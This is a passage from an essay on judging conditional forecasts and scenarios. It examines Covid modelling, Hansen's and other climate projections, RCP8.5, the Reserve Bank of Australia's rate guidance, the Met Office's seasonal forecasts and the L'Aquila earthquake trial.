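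In early 2020, governments made the opposite mistake. Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, said in her statement for its *Module 2 Report* that all four British governments knew up to 80% of the population might catch Covid-19 in the reasonable worst case. She concluded that they had failed to appreciate the danger and called February 2020 "a lost month". Her statement does not link this failure to the memory of swine flu.

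### Which scenarios to run

In July 2021, as England prepared to lift most of its remaining restrictions, modellers advising SAGE published central scenarios with 1,000 to 2,000 hospital admissions and 100 to 200 deaths a day at the peak. Ferguson told the BBC that Britain would almost inevitably reach 100,000 cases a day. Cases began to fall that same week and did not reach 100,000 a day until Omicron arrived in December. Critics could fairly count his remark as a missed forecast, because he gave it a high probability and attached no conditions. The scenarios held up better, with admissions and deaths near the bottom of their ranges for much of the late summer.

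The Omicron scenarios caused a bigger argument. *Ninety-ninth SAGE meeting on COVID-19, 16 December 2021* (2021) reported that infections in England were doubling about every two days. SAGE's modellers then published scenarios with up to 6,000 deaths a day. *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee* describes an exchange in which Fraser Nelson, the editor of The Spectator, asked the chairman, Graham Medley, why a London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine study had assumed that Omicron was as deadly as the Delta variant when South African evidence suggested it was milder. The bank JP Morgan had redone the calculation with a milder virus and found that Covid patients would fill only a third as many beds as at the January 2021 peak.

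Medley answered, "We generally model what we are asked to model." He said decision-makers were generally interested only in situations that required a decision, and seemed puzzled that anyone would want a scenario that required no action. Nelson concluded that ministers might never have seen the most likely outcome.

Freedman defended the modellers in *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding*, an article for the Institute for Government. He thought journalists who opposed restrictions had misunderstood Medley's "admission", though he agreed that Medley had worded it confusingly. A year later, Medley told Nelson that he and his colleagues had made sure "the people we were talking to did understand", Nelson reported in *How Britain (narrowly) avoided lockdown last Christmas*. That may be true of officials, but it does not help the public, who saw only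 the published papers.

The modellers had a good reason to concentrate on bad outcomes. When infections double every two days, they grow about elevenfold in a week, so waiting for better evidence could have been very harmful. If Omicron were half as deadly as Delta, deaths would reach the same level just one doubling, or two days, later. But Nelson was right that ministers can't base a decision on bad scenarios alone, because they also need to know whether the disaster is 2% or 50% likely.

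The scenarios without further restrictions had ranged from 600 to 6,000 deaths a day. England imposed no further restrictions, and average daily deaths in the whole United Kingdom peaked below 300. The scenarios were therefore too high, and because their policy condition held, this was a fairer test than Report 9's largest figure ever got. People's caution before Christmas may explain part of the gap, and Omicron's mildness another part. The statistician Simon Wood had argued on television on 20 December that the modelling was unreasonably pessimistic, according to the University of Edinburgh's *BBC Scotland The Nine* (2021).

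### An estimate that became a fact

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on political decisions in November 2025. Its announcement, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), summarises the finding as "too little, too late". Hallett concluded that lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what governments had done and failed to do beforehand.

The report's summary cited a figure from Ferguson's team, stating that modelling "has established" that a lockdown a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. This is a scenario about the past, and nobody can observe the spring of 2020 with an earlier lockdown or with no lockdown.

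Johnston (2026) reported in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two longstanding critics of lockdown policy, had accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. Humpherson, of the official statistics regulator, also objected, warning in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that the summary might mislead readers about what the 23,000 referred to. The paper behind the figure had not made clear that it allowed for the voluntary restrictions in the week before lockdown.

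In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definitive. He pointed out that the full 800-page report says an earlier lockdown "could have" prevented an "estimated" 23,000 deaths. The summary had left out that uncertainty, and the Inquiry has since tightened its checks on statistics in summaries. Connah stood by the main finding, that lockdown should have come a week earlier, because Hallett had based it on all the evidence and not on one model. The regulator had not disputed that finding.

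### Checking the assumptions

Parts of Report 9 can be checked against later evidence. Its estimate of 510,000 deaths can't be given a Brier score, because it had no probability attached and the uncontrolled epidemic it described never happened. Report 9 assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die. In the summer of 2020, a large antibody survey in England, also run by Imperial College, implied a fatality rate of about 0.9% outside care homes. Report 9 also assumed that each case would initially infect 2.4 others, and considered values from 2.0 to 2.6. Later estimates for Britain were mostly nearer 3, which would make an uncontrolled epidemic worse. Finally, it projected that infections would rebound when governments relaxed their measures, and they did that autumn.

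Ferguson and colleagues were most clearly wrong about vaccines, which they expected to take at least 12 to 18 months. Britain gave its first vaccinations outside trials in December 2020, less than nine months after their report. The main objection to suppression, the policy they recommended, was that countries would have to keep it up until a vaccine arrived, so the error made suppression look more burdensome than it was.

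## Climate projections, scenarios and deadlines

Climate scientists also publish scenarios, some of them old enough to compare with several decades of temperatures. Scientists have measured greenhouse gases in the air over the same period, so readers can often tell whether an old projection missed because the gas levels it assumed did not occur or because the model was wrong.

### Two ways to miss

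A climate projection starts from an assumption about how much carbon dioxide (CO2) and other greenhouse gases people will emit. Modellers turn these emissions into concentrations in the air, and the concentrations into "forcing", which is the change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre. A climate model then calculates how much the planet warms in response. McKitrick (2020), an economist who often criticises climate models, splits projections in the same way and points out that the emissions forecasts come from outside the climate model. Roughly,

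warming = forcing × warming per unit of forcing

Suppose a modeller expects 1.5 watts of extra forcing and 0.6°C of warming per watt, and so projects 0.9°C of warming, but the world warms by only 0.6°C. If the forcing rose by just 1 watt, her model had the climate's response right and she overestimated emissions. If it rose by the full 1.5 watts, the climate warmed by only 0.4°C per watt and her model was too sensitive.

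### Hansen's three scenarios

In June 1988 James Hansen, who ran NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a US Senate committee that greenhouse warming had already begun. He also showed projections from a climate model run with three emissions paths. *Global climate changes as forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies three-dimensional model* (Hansen, Fung and colleagues, 1988) described the model that August. *30 years after Hansen's testimony* (Gavin Schmidt, 2018) compared the projections with what happened.

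| Scenario | Assumed emissions | Warming per decade, 1984–2017 | Forcing compared with the real world |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Growing by about 1.5% a year | 0.33°C | Almost twice as high |
| B | Roughly constant | 0.28°C | 20–30% too high |
| C | Drastic cuts by 2000 | 0.16°C | About 40% too low |
| Observed | | 0.19–0.21°C | |

Actual forcing fell between scenarios B and C. Scenarios A and B were close on CO2 but had too much of other gases, especially chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Hansen's team had designed the scenarios in 1983, four years before governments agreed to phase CFCs down. Schmidt found that the CFC error alone was almost as large as scenario B's total overestimate of forcing.

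Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, started the comparison in 1988 and found that Scenario B had projected about 54% too much warming, while its forcing had grown 27% too fast. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the model still warmed roughly 21% too much for each unit of forcing. The excess is within the measurement uncertainty, but it suggests that the model was somewhat too sensitive, as Schmidt also thought. His correction was a little generous to the model, because he cut B's trend by 20–30% to get 0.20–0.22°C per decade, whereas dividing it by 1.2 to 1.3 gives 0.22–0.23°C. He works at the institute that built the model and co-wrote the 2020 paper.

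Hansen and his co-authors had called B "perhaps the most plausible of the three" and expected A to turn out too high. But in his testimony to the senators, reprinted in Salem Press' *James Hansen Makes the Case for Climate Change*, Hansen described A as "business as usual". He had told Congress in November 1987 that B was the most plausible, but *Thoughts on Hansen et al 1988*, a critical post on the blog Climate Audit, points out that he did not repeat this in June.

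Ten years later the climatologist Patrick Michaels told Congress that the forecast had been "an astounding failure", as quoted by Skeptical Science. He compared a projected rise of 0.45°C between 1988 and 1997 with an observed 0.11°C. The 0.45°C came from Scenario A, and Michaels had erased Scenarios B and C from his graph. He had some excuse for looking at A first, given Hansen's phrase, but none for removing the scenario that Hansen had called more plausible. Ten years is also a short time for separating a warming trend from natural variation.

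### Seventeen old projections

Hausfather and colleagues searched for published projections that gave both future temperatures and future CO2 levels. They evaluated 17, the oldest from 1970 and the newest from 2001. Oil companies' internal projections were not among them.

They first compared each projected temperature trend with the observed one, and called the two consistent if the 95% range for the difference included zero. Ten of the 17 passed. Four of the others had projected too much warming and three too little. They then compared the amount of warming per unit of forcing, which they expressed as the warming that would accompany a doubling of CO2:

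implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from doubling CO2. On this test, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

Hausfather and colleagues also gave every projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming that temperatures would not change. The correction did not raise the average score, which stayed at 0.69, and it lowered the score of J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection from 0.91 to 0.41. Before the correction, two errors in Mitchell's projection had cancelled out. He had left out the time the oceans take to warm up, which made his projection too hot, and every greenhouse gas except CO2, which made it too cool.

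The scores for Hansen's scenarios changed even more.

| Scenario | Skill on temperature alone | Skill after correcting for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.28 |

All three scenarios came from the same model. Scenario C matched measured temperatures best, but it assumed drastic emissions cuts that nobody made. Its low corrected score is partly an artifact of the method, because C's forcing stops rising in 2000 while its oceans keep warming, which makes the model look more sensitive than it was.

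These results are good evidence that the modellers understood how the climate responds to greenhouse gases, but weaker evidence that anyone could have planned around the projected temperatures. Most of the 17 projections overestimated future CO2, and the corrected test doesn't count those errors, including any that came from converting emissions into concentrations. An engineer who designed a drainage system in 1988 for Scenario B's temperatures would have had the wrong temperatures whether the error came from the climate model or its inputs. The consistency test is also easier to pass when the uncertainty is large, and the skill of the 2001 projection could have been anywhere from slightly below zero to almost perfect.

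### How 2030 became a deadline

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published *Global Warming of 1.5 °C*. People later drew a 2030 deadline from two of its headline statements. The first was that warming was "likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052" if it continued at the current rate. The second was that CO2 emissions fell by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 in model pathways that kept warming to about 1.5°C. Both statements were conditional, and neither was a forecast of disaster in 2030.

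*The Guardian*'s headline that day was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN", though Watts (2018) specified in the article that the dozen years were for keeping warming to 1.5°C. In January 2019 the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said young people thought the world was "going to end in 12 years if we don't address climate change", The Washington Times reported. She later said that only someone with "the social intelligence of a sea sponge" would take this literally, according to the Washington Free Beacon. But she kept the deadline, and her pinned tweet, quoted in Fox News' *Democrats claim world will end in 12 years, scientists disagree*, gave "12 years left to cut emissions in half". This was close to what the IPCC had written, but it omitted the 1.5°C target that the cut was meant to meet.

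Climate scientists objected almost at once. "12 years isn't a deadline, and climate change isn't a cliff we fall off", Kate Marvel of NASA said in Axios' *Climate scientists refute 12-year deadline to curb global warming* (2019), calling it a slope instead. Myles Allen, a lead author of the IPCC report, rejected both common readings of the slogan, that chaos would arrive in 12 years and that people had 12 years in which to act. In *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric* (2019), he gave about 2040 as the best estimate for reaching 1.5°C. Getting 2030 meant assuming that the world had already warmed by 1.2°C and was warming by 0.25°C per decade, so that the remaining 0.3°C would take 12 years. Both figures were possible but at the high end of the range. Even pathways that met the deadline by halving emissions by 2030 gave only a one-in-two to two-in-three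 chance of staying below 1.5°C.

*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how the climate deadline came about. In 1992 governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Scientists and officials turned the danger into a temperature limit, then into a budget of CO2 that people could still emit, and then into the time left before the budget ran out. Each step made the problem easier to grasp. But the time left depends on how fast people emit, so a countdown clock shows the result of one scenario without stating the rate of emissions it assumes.

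Asayama and colleagues thought the deadline would backfire. If the disaster people had been told to expect did not arrive on time, they might trust climate science less, as they would someone who cries wolf. Politicians might look for ways to extend the deadline, for example by letting temperatures exceed the limit for a few decades or by reflecting sunlight back into space. They might also use an "emergency" to justify authoritarian measures. Asayama and colleagues wanted the IPCC to contradict the slogan publicly, because its silence looked like agreement. They had no data showing that deadlines reduce trust, and evidence from tornado and hurricane warnings suggests that a cry-wolf effect is possible but far from certain.

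In 2018 the climate activist Greta Thunberg shared a warning that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years. In June 2023, Instagram users treated this deadline for action as her predicted date for the end of the world and announced that the day had come. O'Rourke (2023) rated their claim false in *Social media posts distort 2018 Greta Thunberg tweet*. The original warning was still a poor one, because it tied human extinction to a five-year limit that the IPCC had never supported.

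A deadline can pass without any visible event and still prove partly right. In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in *Nature* that if emissions kept rising beyond 2020, or even stayed level, the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement would become "almost unattainable" (cited in Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines*, 2020). Emissions fell during the pandemic and then rose again. By 2026 the scientists who design emissions scenarios could no longer find a plausible path that kept warming to 1.5°C without a significant overshoot, though their lowest path peaked at about 1.7°C, still below the agreement's 2°C limit. The essay therefore seems right about the 1.5°C goal but too pessimistic about the 2°C one. A critic in 2021 could not have judged it from the lack of visible change.

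### The ice that stayed

Some climate predictions with specific dates failed. In December 2007, after Arctic sea ice had shrunk to a record low, Wieslaw Maslowski of the US Naval Postgraduate School presented a projection that the Arctic Ocean could be free of ice in summer by 2013. He suggested that even this might be too cautious, because his data did not include the latest losses. Al Gore, the former vice president, mentioned the work in his Nobel lecture that week. In 2009 he told the Copenhagen climate conference that the Arctic had a 75% chance of being ice-free for part of the summer within five to seven years. He attributed the number to Maslowski, who told *The Times* that he did not know how Gore had arrived at it. Peter Wadhams of the University of Cambridge predicted in 2012 that the summer ice would be gone by 2015 or 2016.

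Scientists usually call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometres of ice remains. The lowest extent of the 2010s, in September 2012, was about 3.4 million. Gore's 75% therefore gets a Brier score of 0.56, more than twice the 0.25 he would have got for saying 50%.

The IPCC had been much more cautious. Its 2007 assessment reported that late-summer ice disappeared almost entirely by the latter part of the century in some projections. The assessment compared many models, while Maslowski relied on one regional model and a few years of rapid loss, and Wadhams extended a recent trend. The ice loss then slowed. But the ice had been melting faster than most of the IPCC's models projected, and in 2013 the IPCC moved its date up to before the middle of the century if emissions stayed very high.

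Changes in emissions cannot explain these failures, because no realistic change over five or seven years would have made much difference to the ice. Critics can fairly count the failures against Maslowski, Gore and Wadhams, but not against the IPCC, which had said something different.

### "Business as usual" again

The longest dispute about a climate scenario concerns RCP8.5, which researchers published in 2011 as the highest of four standard emissions paths. The 8.5 is the radiative forcing it reaches in 2100, in watts per square metre. According to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, its designers meant it to represent about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. In 2013 the IPCC's best estimate of the warming it would cause by the end of the century was 4.3°C.

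Many researchers then called RCP8.5 "business as usual", the phrase Hansen had used for Scenario A. The phrase can mean a world without new climate policies, as the designers had assumed, or what will probably happen. Detlef van Vuuren, who has long helped to lead this kind of work, told McSweeney and colleagues that the second meaning was always wrong and that RCP8.5 had "never been a likely outcome". Even the 90th percentile is easy to misread, because it describes a collection of studies, not a 10% chance that the real world would emit that much.

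RCP8.5 looked more reasonable in 2011 than it does now, because global emissions had grown by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%. Emissions later flattened, and over the past ten years they have been closer to RCP4.5, one of the middle paths. Two researchers argued in 2017 that RCP8.5 required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which they considered exceptionally unlikely. Its defenders replied that total emissions so far were still consistent with it, that some dangers appear only at high levels of warming, and that warming might release more CO2 and methane from natural sources.

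In April 2026 van Vuuren and his colleagues published seven new scenarios and wrote that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor "have become implausible". They cited the cost of renewable energy, the arrival of climate policy and recent emissions (quoted in Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026). Only the arrival of climate policy contradicts RCP8.5's assumption that there would be none. Cheap solar panels would have reduced emissions to some extent even without climate policy, though policy also helped to make them cheap. So the designers can't defend RCP8.5 just by pointing out that it assumed no policy, because its projection of emissions without policy now looks doubtful too.

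The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, argued in its *RCP8.5* that the scenario had underpinned tens of thousands of studies and misinformed costly rules. It is right that the label "business as usual" misled people, and the researchers who used it are responsible for that. But a study of how 4.3°C of warming would affect harvests still applies to that amount of warming. The new high scenario projects about 3.3°C of warming in 2100, with a range from 2.5°C to 4.4°C, so 4.3°C has moved from the middle of the highest scenario's range to near its upper end.

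President Trump wrote on 16 May 2026 that the UN's leading climate body had admitted its RCP8.5 projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", as McSweeney and colleagues report. The IPCC had made no such admission and had not designed the scenario, which comes from a separate group of researchers. Eos, a magazine for earth scientists, also credits the scenario to the IPCC in the headline of *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario*. A year earlier, an executive order from Trump's White House had more accurately described RCP8.5 as "a worst-case scenario" and objected to presenting it as likely. *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* (Yandell, 2026) explains that the scenario was replaced in a regularly scheduled revision. After climate talks failed later in the year, Trump claimed that a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier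 science, which Yandell (2026) also found to be false in *Trump Incorrectly Claims ‘Extreme’ Climate Science Was ‘Debunked’*.

### The Department of Energy's report

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a review of climate science by five researchers who doubt the mainstream view, including McKitrick. They argued that climate models "run hot", that the high emissions scenarios were implausible, and that the two together exaggerated future warming. Models and scenarios are the same two factors discussed earlier, so the claims about each can be checked separately.

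The part about emissions was largely right about RCP8.5, but the part about models was much weaker. Some recent models do warm too fast, but the IPCC had acknowledged this in 2021 and adjusted its main projections to fit observed warming, so those projections were not an average of the raw models. Hausfather complained that the five had used a chart from the supplement to his 2020 paper, which showed that early modellers overestimated CO2, but had left out the paper's main finding that the models had performed well. The chart showed an error in the emissions half of the projections, which is not evidence that the models were too sensitive.

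More than 85 scientists, organised by the climate researchers Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, responded with a review of over 400 pages. The department disbanded the group that September. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees when it set the group up. The ruling was procedural and did not settle any questions about the climate.

In August 2026 the administration proposed removing most references to RCP8.5 and its successor from the government's Fifth National Climate Assessment. Dessler (2026), in *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*, called this a serious mistake. Relabelling the scenario as an unlikely worst case would correct the error critics complain about. Deleting it would also remove information about the effects of severe warming, which planners need even if they think such warming is improbable.

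### Scoring the condition

AI forecasters could use Hausfather and colleagues' method if they publish their inputs along with their forecasts. Suppose a forecaster expects the computing power used for training to grow 16-fold in two years, and expects each doubling of it to double the length of the tasks that AI can complete. She projects tasks 16 times as long, but they turn out to be only four times as long. If computing power also grew fourfold, she was right about how AI responds to it but wrong about how much companies would build. If computing power did grow 16-fold, each doubling of task length took two doublings of computing power, so her theory of AI progress was wrong.

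She should also say how likely she thinks the 16-fold growth is, because governments and customers have to plan for what will happen and can't do that from a conditional claim alone. When the date comes, critics can use the Brier score to evaluate her probability for the growth in computing power, and can evaluate her claim about the response using the growth that occurred.

An AI forecaster and her critics need to agree on how to measure computing power before the forecast's deadline. Climate scientists could correct Hansen's projections fairly because others had measured greenhouse gases independently for decades and physicists knew how much heat each one traps. There is less agreement about what drives AI progress. If a forecaster can choose after a miss whether to correct for chips, money, data or regulation, she will probably find a correction that makes her look right.

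## Institutions and scientists that hedged, changed or stopped their forecasts

The models of reputation predict that blame makes forecasters quieter, and several institutions did change what they publish after the public blamed them for a forecast. But blame may not have caused these changes. The forecast may have been wrong, or the emergency that prompted it may have ended.

### The date that borrowers remembered

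In March 2020 the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) cut its main interest rate, the cash rate, to 0.25%. The RBA said it would not raise the rate until employment was recovering and it was confident that inflation would stay between 2% and 3%. Over the following year it added dates to this guidance, which it later listed in a review of the guidance.

| When | Cash rate | What the bank said about timing |
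|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 0.25% | Rates would stay put "for some years, but not forever" |
| October 2020 | 0.25% | No rise expected for at least three years |
| February 2021 | 0.1% | Conditions for a rise not expected "until 2024 at the earliest" |
| July 2021 | 0.1% | Not before 2024 in the bank's central scenario |
| November 2021 | 0.1% | No rise before 2024 still possible, but so was an earlier one |
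| May 2022 | 0.35% | First rise, with more to come |

The bank had committed to leaving rates unchanged until inflation was "sustainably" in its target range (Odyssean guidance), and had forecast when that would happen (Delphic guidance). Inflation rose about two years earlier than forecast. In May 2022 the bank judged that its condition had been met and raised the rate, so it kept its commitment even though its forecast was wrong.

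Most people had heard only that interest rates would not rise until 2024. Philip Lowe, the bank's governor, had tried to correct them. When a journalist asked in February 2021 whether a "3 to 4 year pledge" was too good to be true, he answered, "I haven't pledged anything."

The borrowers still had reasons for their reading. A central bank sets the cash rate itself, and this one wanted people to borrow and spend. According to its review, the board considered describing the uncertainty more fully, but worried that this might "muddy" the message and weaken the policy. The bank also had a target for holding down the interest rate on a government bond that matured in April 2024, and dropping the date from its forecast would have made that target less believable. In March 2021 Lowe said the bank remained committed to the bond target and was not considering removing it, but the bank removed it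 that November.

The bank controlled the outcome, invited people to rely on what it said and benefited when they did. Those are features of a promise, and they matter more than Lowe's objection to a word. But nearly every statement the bank made included the condition. The fairest criticism is that the bank let people treat its date as firmer than it was because that suited its policy.

Its forecast was no worse than many others. As late as February 2022, Sweden's central bank still expected to make its first rate rise in 2024. New Zealand's central bank instead committed in March 2020 to holding its rate for at least a year, then switched to guidance that gave conditions but no date. A year is short enough for a central bank to keep such a commitment through most surprises.

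### An apology and a new governor

By November 2022 the cash rate had risen by 2.75 percentage points to 2.85%. If the lender passed on the full rise, a borrower with a variable-rate loan of A$500,000 would pay A$13,750 more a year in interest. Lowe apologised to a Senate committee that month. Reuters' *Australia's top central banker apologises for past rate guidance* (2022) reports that he described the guidance as conditional on how the economy developed. Inquirer's *Australia’s top central banker apologizes for past rate guidance* quotes him as saying that the public "didn't get the caveats". He said the bank would not use such wording again. He was sorry that people had acted on the guidance and now regretted doing so, but said it had seemed right at the time.

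The bank's review, from the same year, acknowledges that many people took the guidance as "a promise" and thought the bank had broken it in May 2022, and that this did "considerable reputational damage". The board decided that its guidance would normally be short-term and expressed in words instead of dates, and that it would sometimes give none. It would keep publishing economic forecasts and the path of interest rates they assume, but leave other people to work out when rates might move.

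Blame was one cause of this change, since the bank itself cites the damage to its reputation as part of the lesson. Another was that the date had turned out wrong, which is a good reason to avoid such dates even if nobody complains. Circumstances had also changed. The bank had used such dates because rates were close to zero and it could hardly cut further, and it went back to vaguer guidance once rates rose. It has not ruled out firmer guidance in another crisis, so we won't know how much the blame changed its behaviour until then.

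It is less clear whether Lowe lost his job because of the guidance. In July 2023 the government announced that his deputy, Michele Bullock, would replace him in September, although he had been willing to stay. In *Meet Michele Bullock, the RBA insider* (Monash Lens, 2023), an economist gave three reasons for denying him a second term. One was that the guidance had "effectively promised" households low rates until 2024. Another was that he had kept rates too high before the pandemic, which by the economist's own estimate led to the loss of more than 270,000 jobs.

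The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, denied that any single decision lay behind the choice. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference*, he said that five of the eight previous governors had not had their terms extended, but conceded that the most recent ones had. A government has every reason to make such a denial about an independent central bank, so it is weak evidence. Chalmers also said he wanted a "fresh leadership perspective" to carry out the 51 recommendations for reforming the bank that an outside review had made that April. The guidance probably made Lowe easier to replace, but the evidence doesn't show that he would have stayed without it.

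Lowe thought no other issue had defined his term as much as the guidance. In his last speech as governor, *Some closing remarks* (Lowe, 2023), he said the public had widely taken it as a commitment when it was a conditional statement. He listed the promise about 2024 among things he had never said, along with advice that everyone should get a flatmate.

Lowe's successor, Michele Bullock, has been more guarded. By May 2024 the bank had hired more media advisers and Bullock was "going out of her way" to avoid Lowe's mistakes, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Michele Bullock's run of good news may be about to end* (2024). Richardson reports in *RBA fails to push back* that she told an audience, "You know I don't do forward guidance". In December 2025 a journalist asked her whether rates were more likely to rise or fall the next year. She replied that she didn't like making "probabilistic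 statements", according to the RBA's *Media conference Monetary Policy Decision* (2025). She then said she saw no cuts "for the foreseeable future" and that the question was whether rates would stay where they were or go up.

Bullock's statement is a forecast, and a useful one for anyone choosing a mortgage, but nobody can score it because it has no probability or end date. The bank had got into trouble because people remembered a date and forgot its condition. Giving odds would have been one way to prevent that. Leaving out both the date and the odds protects the bank but gives borrowers less information.

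### The barbecue summer

Britain's national weather service, the Met Office, gave odds, but this did not protect it from criticism. In April 2009 it forecast that summer temperatures would probably be above average and rainfall near or below average. In its press release, it wrote that it was "odds on for a barbecue summer". Ewen McCallum, the chief meteorologist, presented the forecast at a special press conference. The Independent (2009) reported that he explained that with so much bad news around, "we've got a good news story".

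June was warm and dry, but July was so wet that the Met Office revised its forecast for the rest of the season. The Met Office's *A wet summer comes to a close* later reported that 323 mm of rain fell on the United Kingdom that summer, about 34% above the 241 mm average it used. The mathematics magazine *Plus* put the excess at 40%, possibly because it used a different average.

The Met Office had estimated that its forecast had a 65% chance of being right. Accounts differ on when the public learned this. Plus reports that the Met Office revealed the figure in August, under mounting criticism, but Connor (2009), in *Why did the Met Office get it so wrong?*, had already printed it on 30 July. 4NI's *Met Office dampens barbeque summer forecast* (2009) reports that McCallum warned at the time of a one-in-three chance that the forecast would be wrong. The slogan also gave a rough probability,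 since "odds on" means more likely than not in betting, but people remembered the barbecue instead.

One miss on a 65% forecast is weak evidence against a forecaster, but the Met Office's next forecast was worse. It gave a one-in-seven chance of a cold winter, and Britain then had its coldest in 30 years. The Met Office was then sorting seasons into three groups, so a forecast based only on the historical record would have given a cold winter about a one-in-three chance. The Brier score of that forecast for a cold winter is 0.44, against 0.73 for the Met Office's. At the end of December, with snow already on the ground, the Met Office raised the chance of further cold to 45%.

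In March 2010 the Met Office announced that it would stop issuing seasonal forecasts to the public and instead publish a monthly outlook, updated every week. Its statement, quoted by the British outdoors news site grough (2010), said that science could not "absolutely promise a certain type of weather" months ahead. It also said that seasonal forecasts were of little use to the public, who had told its researchers they would prefer a monthly outlook. In the same article, grough wrote that the Met Office had "promised" a barbecue summer.

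The Met Office's official reason for stopping its seasonal forecasts in 2010 was that British seasons are hard to predict. A blogger at the University of Reading, which has a large meteorology department, did not believe this, arguing that forecasters had long known about the difficulty. The blogger thought the forecasts' decline began with the barbecue forecast.

### The forecast that went to planners

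The Met Office's later handling of the information supports the blogger. It continued its long-range work and introduced a new three-month outlook in October 2011. Hewson (2012) explains in *The new Met Office strategy for seasonal forecasts* that severe winters had disrupted infrastructure and made the government want such a product, and that the Met Office's model had shown some skill for Britain in tests on past seasons. The outlook showed the full range of possible outcomes next to what was normal for the season.

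According to BBC News' *Met Office three-month forecast was 'not helpful'* (2013), the Met Office sent its three-month outlook to emergency planners but withheld it from the public after being ridiculed in 2009. The BBC had to use a freedom of information request to get the outlook for spring 2012. It had slightly favoured dry weather for April to June, but Britain then had its wettest April since records began in 1910. In an internal analysis, the Met Office admitted that the advice was "not helpful".

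Julia Slingo, its chief scientist, argued that the outlook had not been wrong, because it gave only probabilities. It gave a 10–15% chance that the season would be among the wettest fifth and a 20–25% chance that it would be among the driest fifth, when 20% would be normal for each. She is right that one wet spring can't refute these probabilities. But she also told the BBC that she had thought it right to stress the risk of continued drought as a precaution. Stressing a risk as a precaution is advice, and mixing advice into a forecast makes both harder to judge. She thought the outlooks gave very helpful advice about 65% of the time.

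Blame therefore probably did more to end the public forecasts than the Met Office admitted, though it kept making forecasts after it stopped publishing them. It may have treated planners differently because someone who buys grit for a whole county can use a small shift in the odds, while a family booking a holiday can't. It may also have wanted to avoid blame. In the model of silence, a forecaster speaks when the penalty for a false alarm is low, and planners who know how weak a seasonal forecast is will punish a miss less than newspapers do.

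After an inquiry in 2012, a committee of MPs urged the Met Office to communicate carefully and make the uncertainty clear, HuffPost UK reported. The Met Office's three-month outlook is now open to anyone. The edition for May to July 2026, in its *Weather services for contingency planners*, classes the middle 60% of past seasons as "near average" and the fifth at each end as unusual, and shows how far the chances differ from normal. The Met Office tells planners to use the outlook only as a "watching brief" and not to commit resources based on it.

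The Met Office has become so wary of being misread that it now denies that its three-month outlook is a forecast. "3-Month Outlooks are not forecasts", it wrote in *What does a 3 Month Outlook really tell us?*, because they do not say that a summer will definitely be hot. By that definition, the "barbecue summer" prediction of 2009 wasn't a forecast either. A statement that hot weather is more likely than usual is a forecast in the ordinary sense, and calling it something else concedes the point to people who think forecasts are guarantees. Even so, the British public can again see the odds for the coming season, in more detail than in 2009.

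### L'Aquila

In Italy, a reassurance about earthquake risk proved wrong and led to a prison sentence. Small tremors had shaken the city of L'Aquila for months when members of the government's Major Risks Commission met there on 31 March 2009. A laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, had been alarming residents with his own earthquake predictions. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed with the interviewer that people could go and have a glass of wine. At the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi called a major earthquake unlikely but said nobody could rule it out.

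Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years. In his written reasons, he blamed the seven for a superficial assessment of the risk and for reassurances that had persuaded some of the victims to stay indoors, when local custom was to go outside after a strong tremor. Much of the world's press reported instead that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the six experts in November 2014. It held De Bernardinis alone responsible for the reassurances and cut his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

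The clearest reaction came the day after the convictions, when Luciano Maiani, the physicist who then led the Major Risks Commission, resigned along with other senior members. He said the commission could not work calmly under such conditions.

Other officials seem to have become quicker to issue warnings. In January 2013, a few days after a moderate earthquake in Garfagnana, a mountainous part of Tuscany, the Civil Protection Department passed on seismologists' advice that more shocks were possible. Mayors told residents to leave their homes, and thousands spent a winter night outside. No damaging earthquake came that night. Many Italians attributed this caution to the trial. The timing fits, since officials had just seen colleagues sentenced for reassuring the public too much, and none for raising a false alarm. But so soon after an earthquake, cautious mayors might have done the same without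 the trial.

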